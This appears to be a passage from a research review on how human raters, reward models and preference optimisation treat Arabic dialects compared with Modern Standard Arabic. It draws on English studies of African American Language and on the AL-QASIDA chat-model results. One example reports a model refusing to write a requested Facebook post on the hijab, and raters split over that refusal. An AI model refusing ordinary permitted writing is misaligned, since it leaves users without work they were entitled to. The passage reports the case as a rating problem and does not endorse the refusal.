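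Raters judged whether an answer violated widely recognized norms and values, and the form had no question about language variety. A rater could still have treated variety as a matter of norms, for instance by finding a colloquial answer about the Quran disrespectful. Altinisik and colleagues do not compare scores for MSA and dialectal answers, so the published results do not show whether this happened. The reasons they counted for low scores were secular or Western framing, excessive neutrality, approval of forbidden conduct, errors of fact or scripture, and answers that missed the point, none of which concerns variety. However, they found these reasons by searching the raters' justifications for recurring keywords, so they could have missed occasional complaints about dialect.

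The models may also have written too little dialect for anyone to complain about. The researchers say they are releasing the annotations, so others could calculate each answer's ALDi score and check whether more dialectal answers received lower ratings. They would need to compare answers from the same model on similar subjects, since a model that writes more dialect may also give better or worse advice.

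### Alexandria's five-point scale

El Mekki and colleagues did ask about variety. They had native speakers rate translations from English into dialect by six language models, with separate scores for meaning, grammatical gender, and what they call "dialectness and fluency". The last of these has five levels:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Sounds native and contains no MSA |
| 4 | Correct dialect, slightly stiff but clearly local |
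| 3 | Mixes dialect and MSA, awkward or translated in tone |
| 2 | Correct Arabic, but in MSA |
| 1 | Gibberish, entirely the wrong dialect, or not Arabic |

The raters scored meaning without regard to dialect, so a perfect MSA translation could get 5 for meaning and 2 for dialectness. The instructions are slightly inconsistent about the dialectness score, since the scale gives correct MSA a 2 but an example about Moroccan gives it "1–2".

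Applied to the coffee stain answers from earlier, with Egyptian as the target, the scale gives the MSA answer 2 and the Egyptian one 5. A third answer might mix the two:

اغسل البقعة بالماء البارد على طول، وبعدين ضع عليها قليلاً من الخل.

The words for "right away" and "then" are Egyptian, and the rest is MSA. This answer would get about 3, more than the flawless MSA answer. If the user had asked for Moroccan, the Egyptian answer would drop to 1 and the MSA answer would still get 2. That ranking makes sense for a Moroccan who reads MSA comfortably. It is harder to apply to neighbouring dialects, because raters have to decide for themselves whether a Syrian answer is "entirely" wrong for a Palestinian.

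Scoring dialectness and fluency together also hides some differences. A stiff translation that is consistently in the local dialect gets 4, and fluent MSA gets 2. The scale has no obvious place for an answer in authentic dialect that rambles or contradicts itself.

Scoring meaning separately from dialectness was useful, though. The models' translations averaged above 3 out of 5 for meaning in most countries, but dialectness fell to about 2 for some combinations of model and country. With a single overall score, El Mekki and colleagues could not have told whether a model had misunderstood the English or had understood it and answered in MSA.

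### MSA words in a dialectal answer

On this scale, a perfect answer contains no MSA, but native speakers don't avoid MSA on every subject. *Alexandria*'s own translators reported that dialect often lacked technical terms in fields such as mining and logistics, so they used MSA or foreign words instead. A rater who applied the top level literally would mark down a chatbot's answer about geology for using MSA terms that an Egyptian geologist would also use.

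Altakrori and colleagues gave their translators more freedom to use MSA. In their guidelines, they asked for text that reads like a conversation with a friend, but allowed MSA terms where the context called for them. They also warned translators not to invent words just to make a sentence look dialectal. On the form for the later quality check, a translation that used MSA "where dialectal terms exist" scored 2 out of 5, so MSA was a fault only when the dialect offered an alternative.

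A rater who treats every word that also exists in MSA as a sign of MSA will find far more to object to in a good Saudi answer than in a good Moroccan one. Altakrori and colleagues compared the distinct words in the dialectal and MSA versions of their questions. The Saudi and MSA versions shared 70% of the words found in either, the Egyptian and MSA versions 59%, and the Moroccan and MSA versions 41%. The questions are technical, so casual messages would probably overlap less with MSA.

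Altakrori and colleagues told translators to spell their dialect as they normally would. Raters need a similar instruction so that they do not lower the fluency score for an unfamiliar spelling.

### When raters disagree

Raters agree only moderately about dialect. In *Alexandria*, El Mekki and colleagues had pairs of raters score about 50 shared translations in each country that had at least two raters. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when one rater's scores don't predict the other's, was 0.56 for dialectness and fluency and 0.45 for meaning. Raters therefore agreed on dialect at least as well as on meaning, although people often consider dialect more subjective.

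Egypt, Jordan, Sudan, Tunisia and Yemen had only one rater each, so translation quality is hard to separate from the rater's habits. The Jordanian rater gave five of the six models a perfect average of 5.00 for meaning and the sixth 4.98. The Tunisian rater's averages ranged from 2.60 to 3.21. Models tend to translate worse into Maghrebi dialects, but in Morocco, which had more than one rater, the same six models scored between 3.59 and 4.73. At least part of the Tunisian result may therefore come from a strict rater.

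Altinisik and colleagues also found that raters differed widely in strictness. The most lenient raters gave average scores of 4.0 to 4.3, and the strictest gave 1.0 to 2.1. If the strict raters in a preference project are the ones rating Tunisian answers, the developer may conclude that the model is bad at Tunisian. Having raters compare two answers to the same prompt avoids part of this problem, since a strict rater is strict with both.

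Projects settle disagreements in different ways. Altakrori and colleagues had a reviewer accept or reject each translation, and a team leader decided what to do with the rejected ones. This gives a clear result, but it depends heavily on one person's sense of the dialect, and the leader of the Emirati team was Palestinian. In the review stage of *Alexandria*, serious problems went back to the translator or up to the country team's leader. Altinisik and colleagues averaged the three scores.

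Averaging scores works when raters differ slightly in how they apply a shared standard, but it works badly when their standards differ. Altinisik and colleagues describe a case in which a model refused to write a Facebook post on the harms of the hijab. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 because they thought it respected Islamic values, and the third gave it a 1 because the model had not done the task. The average of 3.67 suggests a fairly good answer, though none of the raters judged it that way.

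Raters could also disagree about which variety of Arabic an answer should use. Suppose a model answers an Egyptian Arabic question in the same dialect. A rater who thinks the answer should match the user's dialect might give it 5, while one who thinks all writing should be in MSA might give it 1. The average of 3 looks like indifference, so a developer who trains a reward model on it loses the information that both raters had strong, opposite views. Adding more raters would not help, because they would still be applying different rules. If the guidelines don't say which variety to prefer, the developer should at least keep the individual scores and record where each rater comes from.

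### How much dialect should count

When a form has several items, the developer also has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a user writes in Egyptian, the guidelines call for mirroring, and a rater gives two answers these scores:

| Item | MSA answer | Egyptian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | 4 |
| Fluency | 5 | 4 |
| Dialectal fidelity | 1 | 5 |

The MSA answer has slightly better advice and reads more smoothly, but it is in the wrong variety. Let content and fluency each have a weight of 1, and fidelity a weight of *w*. The totals are:

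MSA answer: 5 + 5 + 1*w* = 10 + *w*

Egyptian answer: 4 + 4 + 5*w* = 8 + 5*w*

The two answers tie when *w* is 1/2, meaning that fidelity counts half as much as each of the other items. The MSA answer wins below that weight, and the Egyptian answer wins above it. With equal weights, the Egyptian answer wins 13 to 11. Without the fidelity item, the MSA answer wins 10 to 8, even though the raters have made no mistakes and have no prejudice against dialect.

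Small changes to the form move the tipping point:

| Change | Egyptian wins if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Correct MSA gets 2 for fidelity, as in *Alexandria* | 2/3 |
| The rater gives the Egyptian answer 5 for fluency | 1/4 |
| The form splits content into three items, with the same one-point gap on each | 1 |

The change in fluency shows how a rater's attitude to dialect can affect an item meant to measure something else. A rater who feels that written Egyptian always looks a little careless may take a point off for fluency, and fidelity then has to count twice as much to compensate. Splitting content into accuracy, completeness and relevance has an even larger effect. With all items weighted equally, the two answers now tie, because the extra content items reduce each remaining item's share of the total.

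The fidelity score also depends on choosing the right target variety. The Egyptian user's letter of complaint to the ministry should be in MSA, so an MSA letter would get 5 for fidelity and an Egyptian one would get 1. With the other scores unchanged, the MSA letter would score higher overall at any weight.

Raters who only pick the better answer still have to weigh content, fluency and fidelity, and two raters who agree on the score for each may choose different winners because they weigh them differently. Separate scores let a developer see this and change the weights later without hiring the raters again.

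### Comparing answers with the same content

To measure the dialect penalty, researchers need pairs like the two coffee stain answers, which differ only in language variety. El Mekki and colleagues did not have such pairs, because their translations came from different models and also differed in accuracy. ArabPref has no dialectal answers to compare, and Altinisik and colleagues asked about cultural norms.

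A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether raters prefer MSA or dialect. Writers would produce each answer in MSA and in the user's dialect, and native speakers would confirm that both versions give the same information and read equally well. One group of raters would choose between them with no instruction about variety, and another would choose after reading a rule such as matching the user's variety. The first group's choices would show raters' default preference, and the difference between the groups would show how much guidelines can change it.

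The question raters are asked could matter as much as the rule. Ferguson observed that educated speakers deny using dialect, which suggests that some people would choose MSA if asked which answer is better written and dialect if asked which they would rather receive. He was describing how people talk about their own speech, which is weak evidence about how they would rate a chatbot. But a developer who asks only for the "better" answer leaves each rater to decide which of those two questions to answer.

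## What reward models learn about dialect

A reward model may score dialectal answers low because raters did. It may also do so when no rater cared whether an answer was in dialect or MSA, if the better answers in its training data happened to be in MSA. In both cases, optimising the chat model against the reward model can turn a small difference in score into a large change in how often the chat model writes dialect.

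### From a win rate to a reward gap

Many reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, describe it as one of the usual ways to learn from preference pairs. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

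P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these chances match the raters' labels as closely as possible. Solving the formula for the scores gives the difference that matches a win rate P:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare MSA and Egyptian answers with the same content and choose MSA 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the MSA answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

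The same gap can arise even when raters ignore variety. Suppose a chat model that is more reliable in MSA writes 100 pairs of answers, each with one in MSA and one in Egyptian Arabic. Raters always pick the answer with better advice, which is the MSA one in 60 pairs. A reward model that could always identify the better advice could predict every label from content alone. But suppose it can do so in only 50 pairs, and the MSA answer has the better advice in 30 of the other 50. For those other 50 pairs, the reward model can use only variety to predict the labels, and the best-fitting score gap in favor of MSA is ln(30/20), again about 0.41. If the reward model applies this gap to all answers, an Egyptian answer scores about 0.41 points lower than an MSA answer with equally good advice.

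Such a penalty can outlast its cause. The next chat model may write excellent Egyptian Arabic, but a reward model trained on the old preference pairs will still give it lower scores. Training on pairs with equivalent content in both varieties, with each variety preferred half the time, would shrink the gap towards zero.

Some preference data, such as the all-MSA pairs in ArabPref by Liang and colleagues, includes no comparisons between varieties. Adding any number to the score of every dialectal answer would not change how well the reward model fits those pairs, because only score differences within a pair count. Training on such data leaves the score gap between varieties to chance, or to tendencies the reward model inherits from the language model it was built on.

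*Fanar* (2025) reports a related problem in the preference training of an Arabic-centred AI platform, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. The model defaulted to one language, and the developers traced this to an imbalance between the numbers of Arabic and English samples. This is only an analogy for MSA and dialect, because the imbalance was between languages, but it shows that a model can favour one language without anyone having preferred it.

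### How optimisation enlarges the gap

A gap of 0.41 seems modest, since it corresponds to a 60–40 split among raters. How much it changes the chat model depends on how hard the developer optimises. Developers usually restrain the optimisation with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chat model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The chat model is then trained to maximise:

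average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A small β lets the model move a long way in pursuit of reward.

To see the effect on dialect, let *q* be the share of dialectal answers before optimisation, *p* the share afterwards, and *g* the reward gap in favour of MSA. If content is equally good in both varieties, only the shares matter, and the quantity to maximise becomes:

−g·p − β [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

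At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

−g − β [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] = 0

Rearranging gives the new odds of a dialectal answer:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(−g/β)

If MSA wins 60% of comparisons, e^(−g) is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Setting β to 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, giving about 0.017. If the chat model started with an even split, this is its new ratio of dialectal to MSA answers, so about 1.7% of its answers are dialectal.

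The same calculation for other values shows how much depends on β:

| MSA win rate among raters | Dialectal share, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

When β is 1, the chat model reproduces the raters' split, so if raters choose the dialectal answer 40% of the time, 40% of the model's answers will be dialectal. With a smaller β, optimisation exaggerates the majority's preference. If Modern Standard Arabic has a 60% win rate and β is 0.1, a chat model that began with 90% dialectal answers would end up with about 13.5%.

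These figures assume that the reward model has learned exactly the gap implied by the win rate, that this gap is the same for every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, and they may also rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a β of 0.1. Answers can vary in content, but the calculation assumes that good and bad advice are equally common in both varieties. If the chat model gives better advice in dialect, the share of dialect will fall less. A dialectal answer offsets a gap of 0.41 if its content is good enough to beat its rival 60% of the time when both are in the same variety.

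The 2% is therefore a warning about scale rather than a forecast for any actual chatbot. Researchers can directly measure whether reward models have such a gap at all.

### A test that isolates the penalty

With pairs like the two coffee stain answers, researchers can measure the dialect penalty by comparing the scores after the same question. To find out whether the reward model also values mirroring, they repeat this with the question in the other variety. For the coffee stain, they would use the Egyptian question and its MSA version:

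كيف أزيل بقعة القهوة من القميص الأبيض؟

Each question gets both answers, so there are four scores. These are invented:

| Question | MSA answer | Egyptian answer | MSA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In MSA | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| In Egyptian | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The average of the two advantages, 0.5, is the general penalty on Egyptian. Half the difference between them, 0.3, is the bonus for matching the variety of the question. Because the bonus is smaller than the penalty, this reward model would still push the chat model to answer an Egyptian question in MSA. If the bonus were larger than the penalty, the advantage in the bottom row would be negative.

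Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Bradley–Terry training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a point to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the predicted win rates. It would not change the outcome of optimisation either, because the chat model's answers do not affect which prompts it gets.

### African American Language in 17 reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran this test on English in *Rejected Dialects*. They compared African American Language (AAL), a variety spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English (here, standard English). They tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Five of these were DPO-trained chat models, whose probabilities can be converted into scores.

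The researchers started with RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They removed items with computer code, which left 1,843. They then translated the prompts and answers into AAL with software that applied ten grammatical rules, such as dropping "is", and further rules that respelled words to reflect pronunciation.

For the mirroring experiment, they held the prompt fixed and compared the scores of the standard and AAL versions of an answer. They report the result as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation:

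| Prompt | Advantage of the standard answer, range across 17 models (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| AAL | 0.34 to 0.85 |

All 17 models scored the standard answer higher on average, even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL). If *d* is based on the paired differences and these are roughly normal, the standard answer scored higher in about 63% of pairs for the model with the weakest preference and about 80% for the model with the strongest. An AAL prompt slightly reduced this advantage in 13 models, left it unchanged in two and slightly increased it in two, so these models barely rewarded answers for matching the prompt's dialect.

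The values of *d* cannot be used directly in the KL formula, which takes the gap in the reward model's own units. A *d* of 0.4 could correspond to a gap of 0.1 in a model whose scores vary little and a gap of 2 in one whose scores vary a lot.

The naturalness of the translations matters a great deal here. In earlier work, AAL-speaking linguistics students checked the respelling rules and rated the preservation of meaning 4.69 out of 5 but naturalness only 3.01. One translated answer reads "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." A reward model may score that low because it looks like a string of typing errors. The researchers also used a classifier that estimates how much a text resembles AAL. The better answers scored 0.06 on average before translation and 0.10 afterwards, while AAL written by people scored 0.39.

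The results were different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 texts by AAL speakers, mostly tweets, with standard English versions written by people. Six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test was limited because the texts were not answers to anything, so the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. The strong penalty is therefore established for rule-translated answers, but we don't yet know whether it holds for answers that an AAL speaker would actually write.

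The researchers also found that the reward models were, on average, 4 percentage points less accurate at telling good answers from bad ones when the prompt and both answers were in AAL. The drop was statistically significant in 12 of the 17 models. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal in standard English, but in AAL it preferred the answer "1234". This problem is separate from the penalty, because a reward model could score both varieties equally on average and still be worse at picking the good answer in dialect, which would give the chat model poorer guidance there.

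Mire and colleagues suggest that a lack of AAL in the training data may partly explain the loss of accuracy. They sampled up to 30,000 items from each public preference dataset they could link to the reward models. These samples averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 on the classifier, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL. The researchers found no public training data for four of the models.

A penalty may also match what users want. The paper cites a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot less favorably than a standard English one on measures including trustworthiness.

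### Ten reward models and the dialect of the question

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports two experiments on ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Yang concludes that reward models reward dialect words in isolation but penalise them in context. The detailed results are less uniform than this, and neither experiment compares two versions of a full answer.

The experiment on context used 1,200 reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for AAL. Each problem was followed by the same correct answer in both conditions, so only the variety of the question changed. Five reward models gave significantly higher scores after the standard question, three gave higher scores after the AAL question, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also depended on the subject:

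| Type of problem | Average score after the standard question minus score after the AAL question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the effects were small, with *d* between −0.25 and 0.25. They compare scores across different questions, and the Bradley–Terry formula leaves those differences undetermined. The results show that a question's wording affects the scores, but a reward model could give lower scores after AAL questions without making the chat model less likely to answer in AAL.

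Yang had each reward model score isolated words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Items found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average 0.55 points higher (*d* = 0.27) than items found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". But these words also differ in meaning and tone, and some, such as "regardless", don't suit the question in any dialect. The result makes it less likely that reward models simply subtract points for each dialect word, but it does not establish that they score dialect higher for being dialect.

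In the study, a reward model built on a pretrained version of Llama, Meta's language model, scored answers 0.41 higher after standard questions than after AAL questions. Another reward model by the same developer, built on the instruction-tuned version, scored answers 0.19 higher after AAL questions. The starting model can therefore reverse a dialect effect, so a developer who tests one reward model cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

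### What carries over to Arabic

The mathematics applies to any two varieties that a reward model can distinguish, and MSA and dialect should be easier to distinguish than standard English and AAL. A single Egyptian negation or future marker can be enough to separate them. A reward model could therefore learn a chance association between MSA and good answers more easily than it would learn one for standard English. The larger differences in vocabulary and grammar may also cause a larger loss of accuracy, especially for Moroccan if the training data contains little of it.

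Raters probably penalize dialect for different reasons in Arabic than in English. Many people who label English answers don't speak AAL, and some associate it with rudeness. Arabic raters all speak some dialect at home, and none grew up speaking MSA. A rater from Cairo is unlikely to find Egyptian offensive or hard to follow, but may still think it doesn't belong in writing. The same rater may judge a Moroccan answer much as someone who doesn't speak AAL judges AAL. The Arabic penalty could therefore depend on how close the answer's dialect is to the rater's own, and a single figure for all dialects would hide this variation.

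Whether a reward model should penalize dialect depends on the genre. A lower score for a dialectal letter to a ministry would be reasonable, but the penalty becomes a problem when it carries over to requests where the user wanted dialect. A test that reports one average for both kinds of request could make a reward model look biased even if it penalizes dialect only where dialect is inappropriate.

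Spelling is the hardest difference to weigh. Unusual respellings may have exaggerated the penalty in the English study, because few people write "ba" for "by". But Egyptians write both أوي and قوي for "very", so a reward model that scores one lower penalises the way some users spell.

### Arabic in reward-model benchmarks

The reward model benchmarks described here include Arabic but do not report separate results for MSA and dialect. Gureja and colleagues translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. Average accuracy across the reward models they tested was lowest in Arabic (62.8%) and highest in Portuguese (68.7%).

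The paper does not specify which variety its Arabic text is in. Google Translate's Arabic output is normally MSA, so the benchmark's Arabic is probably almost all MSA. The low score would then reflect trouble with Arabic in general, including MSA, the variety that reward models should know best. Some of the trouble may come from the translation, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Native speakers checked whether the labels still held after translation into Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, but not Arabic.

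Models also vary widely around the average. Nine of the ten best scored within two points of their own cross-language average on Arabic. The exception, Tülu 2 13B DPO, scored 63.7% on Arabic and 68.1% on average. Reward models that score answers directly, along with DPO models, lost more than 8 points on average between English and the other languages, while language models prompted to judge lost 3. Developers commonly use direct scoring for optimisation, so the larger loss is more relevant here.

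*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) presents CARB, a benchmark for ten cultures with questions on cultural knowledge, values, safety and language. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate English prompts into each culture's language. The top-ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 67.6 on Arabic, its lowest result, compared with an average of 73.0. The benchmark gives only one score for Arabic, so it cannot show whether the model handles Egyptian Arabic worse than MSA.

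*M-Prometheus* (2025), which presents a set of language models trained to judge answers, breaks down accuracy on the Arabic part of M-RewardBench by prompt type. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 96% of ordinary chat pairs but only 67% of hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter M-Prometheus model scored 88% on the ordinary pairs and 51% on the hard ones, which is about as good as guessing. These models are judges rather than scoring models, but their weakness on hard pairs matters for the penalty because surface features such as language variety can have more influence when a model cannot tell which answer has better content.

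*MM-Eval* (2024) avoids direct translation from English and includes a set of items in 122 languages to check whether evaluators are consistent across languages. The same approach would suit Arabic if each dialect had its own set of items, because scores for Egyptian and MSA could then be compared. But if both answers to a prompt are in the same variety, the benchmark measures only accuracy. To detect a penalty, at least some comparisons must be between answers in different varieties.

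The scoring model that Altinisik and colleagues released for cultural appropriateness in Arabic would be a good candidate for such a test. Its scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of answers from chat models it had not seen before. It therefore follows the raters fairly closely, but the correlation doesn't show whether it favours MSA, because if the raters marked down dialect, a scoring model that did the same would correlate better with them.

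### How to test an Arabic reward model

A search found no published use of the paired test on Arabic reward models. The dialect penalty in Arabic is therefore inferred from the mathematics and from evidence in English, and its size is unknown. Measuring it would not be especially expensive, since scoring text with an open reward model is cheap and most of the money would go to writing the text pairs.

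Researchers could reuse the answers from the experiment on human raters proposed earlier. Native speakers from Egypt, the Gulf, the Levant and the Maghreb would write both the questions and the answers. Starting from human-written dialect avoids the main weakness of the AAL study. The questions should include requests for personal advice, explanations and formal documents, with results reported separately for each.

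Every answer would follow both versions of the question, as in the coffee stain table. Some additional versions would help to explain any gap:

| Version of the answer | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| MSA reworded in MSA | The reward model is sensitive to any rewording |
| Dialect with another common spelling | It treats dialect spelling as error |
| Another region's dialect | It distinguishes the user's dialect from dialect in general |
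| MSA with deliberate errors | It penalises faulty language, which gives a scale for comparison |

Comparing the dialect penalty with the penalty for grammatical mistakes in MSA would give developers a more concrete idea of the problem than a value of *d*. A good Egyptian answer might, for example, lose as many points as an MSA answer with three mistakes. Developers should also report the gap in reward units, because the effect of optimisation depends on it. A further set of pairs, each with a correct answer in dialect and a wrong one in MSA, would show how often the penalty is large enough for the wrong answer to score higher.

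With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the test needs about 200 answers per dialect to detect a *d* of 0.2 and about 800 to detect one of 0.1. All the effects in the AAL mirroring experiment were larger than that, so a few hundred answers per dialect should be enough to detect a penalty of similar size.

The human raters' choices would then help to explain the reward model's scores. If raters split evenly between two versions of an answer but the reward model consistently scores the MSA version higher, its preference must come from elsewhere, such as the underlying language model or training pairs in which the MSA answers were better. If raters favour MSA to the same extent, the reward model is reproducing their judgment, and the developer has to decide whether that judgment follows the guidelines.

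### Sentence probabilities in Egyptian Arabic

The closest Arabic evidence concerns language models before preference training. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* compares Cairene with Sa'idi and also tests whether five models assign higher probability to MSA than to Egyptian Arabic. The researchers compared MSA sentences from MADAR, a collection of parallel translations into the Arabic of many cities, with the versions for Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. They summed the log probabilities of each sentence's tokens and corrected for length. Four of the five models gave the MSA version the highest probability more often than any other version. The exception was NileChat, which had extra pretraining on Egyptian text.

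For Cairene and Sa'idi, the researchers built 134 sets of sentences from a collection of Sa'idi text. In most sets, they changed a single feature, such as the future marker, to its Cairene equivalent. They also made an ungrammatical version by putting a meaningless form of similar length in the same place. When the Cairene version was the most probable of the three, the Sa'idi version was still more probable than the ungrammatical one about 90% of the time.

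Such preferences could carry over to a reward model, because developers usually build one by training a pretrained language model to produce a score. But that score measures how good an answer is compared with others to the same question, which is different from how probable the text is. A common but useless reply such as "I don't know" can be very probable and still deserve a low score.

Models trained with DPO show most clearly that a model can assign MSA a much higher probability than dialect without penalizing dialect in its rewards. For these models, Mire and colleagues calculated the reward as the log probability of the answer after preference training minus its log probability in the reference model, which is usually the model before that training. Suppose training raises the log probability of an MSA answer from −20 to −19 and that of an Egyptian answer from −26 to −25. The MSA answer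 is still about 400 times as probable as the Egyptian one (e⁶ ≈ 403), but both have gained one point, so their rewards are equal.

In the English results also, a consistent difference in probability did not produce a consistent difference in reward. Yang measured how well nine pretrained models predicted the same reasoning problems that she later used with reward models. All nine predicted the AAL versions less well, but which version received the higher score varied across the reward models. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used partly different model families and the rewards were for answers rather than for the problems themselves.

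An Arabic model's probabilities are an unreliable guide even to its own behaviour. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* gave three of the models multiple-choice questions with Cairene or Sa'idi features. When two or more features were changed, accuracy was 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points lower for Sa'idi than for Cairene, depending on the model and the set of questions. NileChat's probabilities favoured Cairene sentences about as strongly as those of Jais-2, a model trained on Arabic and English, but its drops in accuracy on Sa'idi questions were less consistently statistically significant. To find out whether a reward model penalises Sa'idi, a developer would have to score Sa'idi answers with it.

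## How post-training shifts answers toward Standard Arabic

A chat model's answers reflect all of its training, including any dialect penalty in a reward model. Outsiders can rarely see the reward model, but they can write to the chat model in dialect and check which variety it answers in. AL-QASIDA, which Robinson and colleagues published in July 2025, does this systematically. Many of the models answered in MSA, and the researchers suggest that post-training can bias models against dialect. Their evidence that models answer in MSA is much stronger than their evidence that post-training is the cause.

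### Nine models and eight dialects

AL-QASIDA covers two countries from each of four regions: Algeria and Morocco, Egypt and Sudan, Palestine and Syria, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, two models specialised in Arabic (AceGPT and SILMA), and Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, where three of the four researchers worked. For Llama and the two Command models, they tested both the chat version and the base model, which has pretraining but no post-training. That makes nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current chatbots.

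In some of the test's prompts, the user writes in dialect and the model should reply in the same dialect without being told to. For these, native speakers translated eight templates, such as "Write a story beginning with this line" and "Reply to this thread", into each dialect, and the researchers inserted tweets, song lyrics, travel phrases and encyclopedia sentences into them. The other prompts are in English and ask for an answer in a named dialect.

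On the dialect prompts, the models fell into roughly this order:

| ADI2 on dialect prompts | Models |
|---|---|
| Highest | Command-R+ base, Llama 3.1 base, Llama 3.1 chat |
| Next | Command-R base |
| Lower | Command-R chat, Command-R+ chat, GPT-4o, AceGPT |
| Lowest | SILMA |

Almost all scores were below 50%. Even for Egyptian and Moroccan, most models scored below 20%. The order was different with English prompts. The base models, AceGPT and Llama 3.1 could not do the task at all. GPT-4o was the only model to score above 13%, and it did so for only half of the dialects.

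The target dialect affected ADI2 scores more than the model did. In a follow-up analysis of Command-R+, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, dialect accounted for about 12% of the variation in ADI2 on dialect prompts, and the model for about 4%. Some of the difference between dialects probably comes from ADI2 itself, which gives lower scores to dialects that closely resemble their neighbours.

### Answers in MSA

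When a model failed, it had usually written MSA rather than the wrong dialect. Robinson and colleagues support this with the correlation between ALDi and ADI2, which was 0.91 for dialect prompts and 0.99 for English ones. These correlations are limited evidence, because ADI2 is ALDi multiplied by another number, so the two would tend to rise and fall together anyway. The distribution of ALDi scores is better evidence, since most answers scored at or near 0, with an occasional answer that was much more dialectal.

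None of the prompt features tested strongly predicted the occasional dialectal answers. How dialectal a prompt was correlated weakly (0.31) with how dialectal the answer was. Strongly dialectal prompts got anything from pure MSA to strong dialect, while prompts close to MSA almost never got a dialectal answer.

Some of the MSA answers may have been reasonable. One template asks for a draft exam question, which a rater applying the genre rule would expect in MSA. Some of the encyclopedia prompts were also barely dialectal. AMIYA used the same source, and Robinson and colleagues report there that its Saudi sentences are closer to its MSA sentences than a reasonable set of MSA paraphrases would be. A model that answers such a prompt in MSA has arguably matched the user's language. Neither reason applies to the English prompts, which name the dialect.

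### Understanding dialect and writing it

The models understood dialect better than they wrote it, scoring higher when translating from dialect into English than the reverse. But the scores measure how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation, and dialect has no standard spelling, so a correct translation into dialect can lose credit for its spelling alone. The gap between understanding and writing is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

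Human ratings avoid this problem. Two native speakers of Egyptian and one of Syrian rated answers from Command-R+, its base model and GPT-4o, with 50 prompts for each model. The answers came in random order without the models' names. The raters used separate scales for three qualities:

| Quality | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 1: does not fulfil the request at all | 3: fulfils it completely |
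| Fluency | 1: not fluent, or not Arabic | 5: indistinguishable from native Arabic text |
| Dialectal fidelity | 1: completely MSA, the wrong dialect, or not Arabic | 5: highly typical of the requested dialect |

A good answer in MSA could therefore get 3 for adherence, 5 for fluency and 1 for dialectal fidelity. The two chat models scored roughly this way. They did what the user asked in fluent Arabic, but mostly in the wrong variety. A model has to understand a message to do what it asks, so these results are better evidence of understanding than the translation scores, although they cover only two dialects and two chat models.

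The raters' scores also bear on whether models write worse in dialect. The researchers found no significant negative correlation between fluency and dialectal fidelity for any model. The strongest relationship was a weak positive one for the Command-R+ base model in Egyptian. With 50 prompts per model and few dialectal answers from the chat models, the test could easily have missed a small loss of fluency. It also covers only the dialect that models wrote without special training.

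### Base models and chat models

If post-training makes models write less dialect, a base model should keep to the user's dialect better than the chat version built from it. Both Command models fit this prediction. Llama 3.1 does not, since its base and chat versions were both in the top group.

Even for Command, the comparison is less direct than it seems, because the two kinds of model do different things with a message. A base model continues text, and text that starts in Egyptian usually goes on in Egyptian. Given the question about the coffee stain, it might write:

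وكمان إزاي أشيل بقعة الشاي؟

A reply such as "And how do I get a tea stain out, too?", written in good Egyptian Arabic, would get a high ADI2 score but wouldn't help a user who asked how to clean a shirt. Similarly, human raters scored the Command-R+ base model higher on dialectal fidelity than the chat models, but found that it followed requests poorly and had low fluency.

Base models also repeated the prompt. ADI2 leaves these copies out, but Robinson and colleagues told human raters that they did not have to lower the fidelity score for copying, so part of the base models' advantage in the human ratings came from the user's own words. The ADI2 comparison is fairer, although it still includes continuations like the one about tea.

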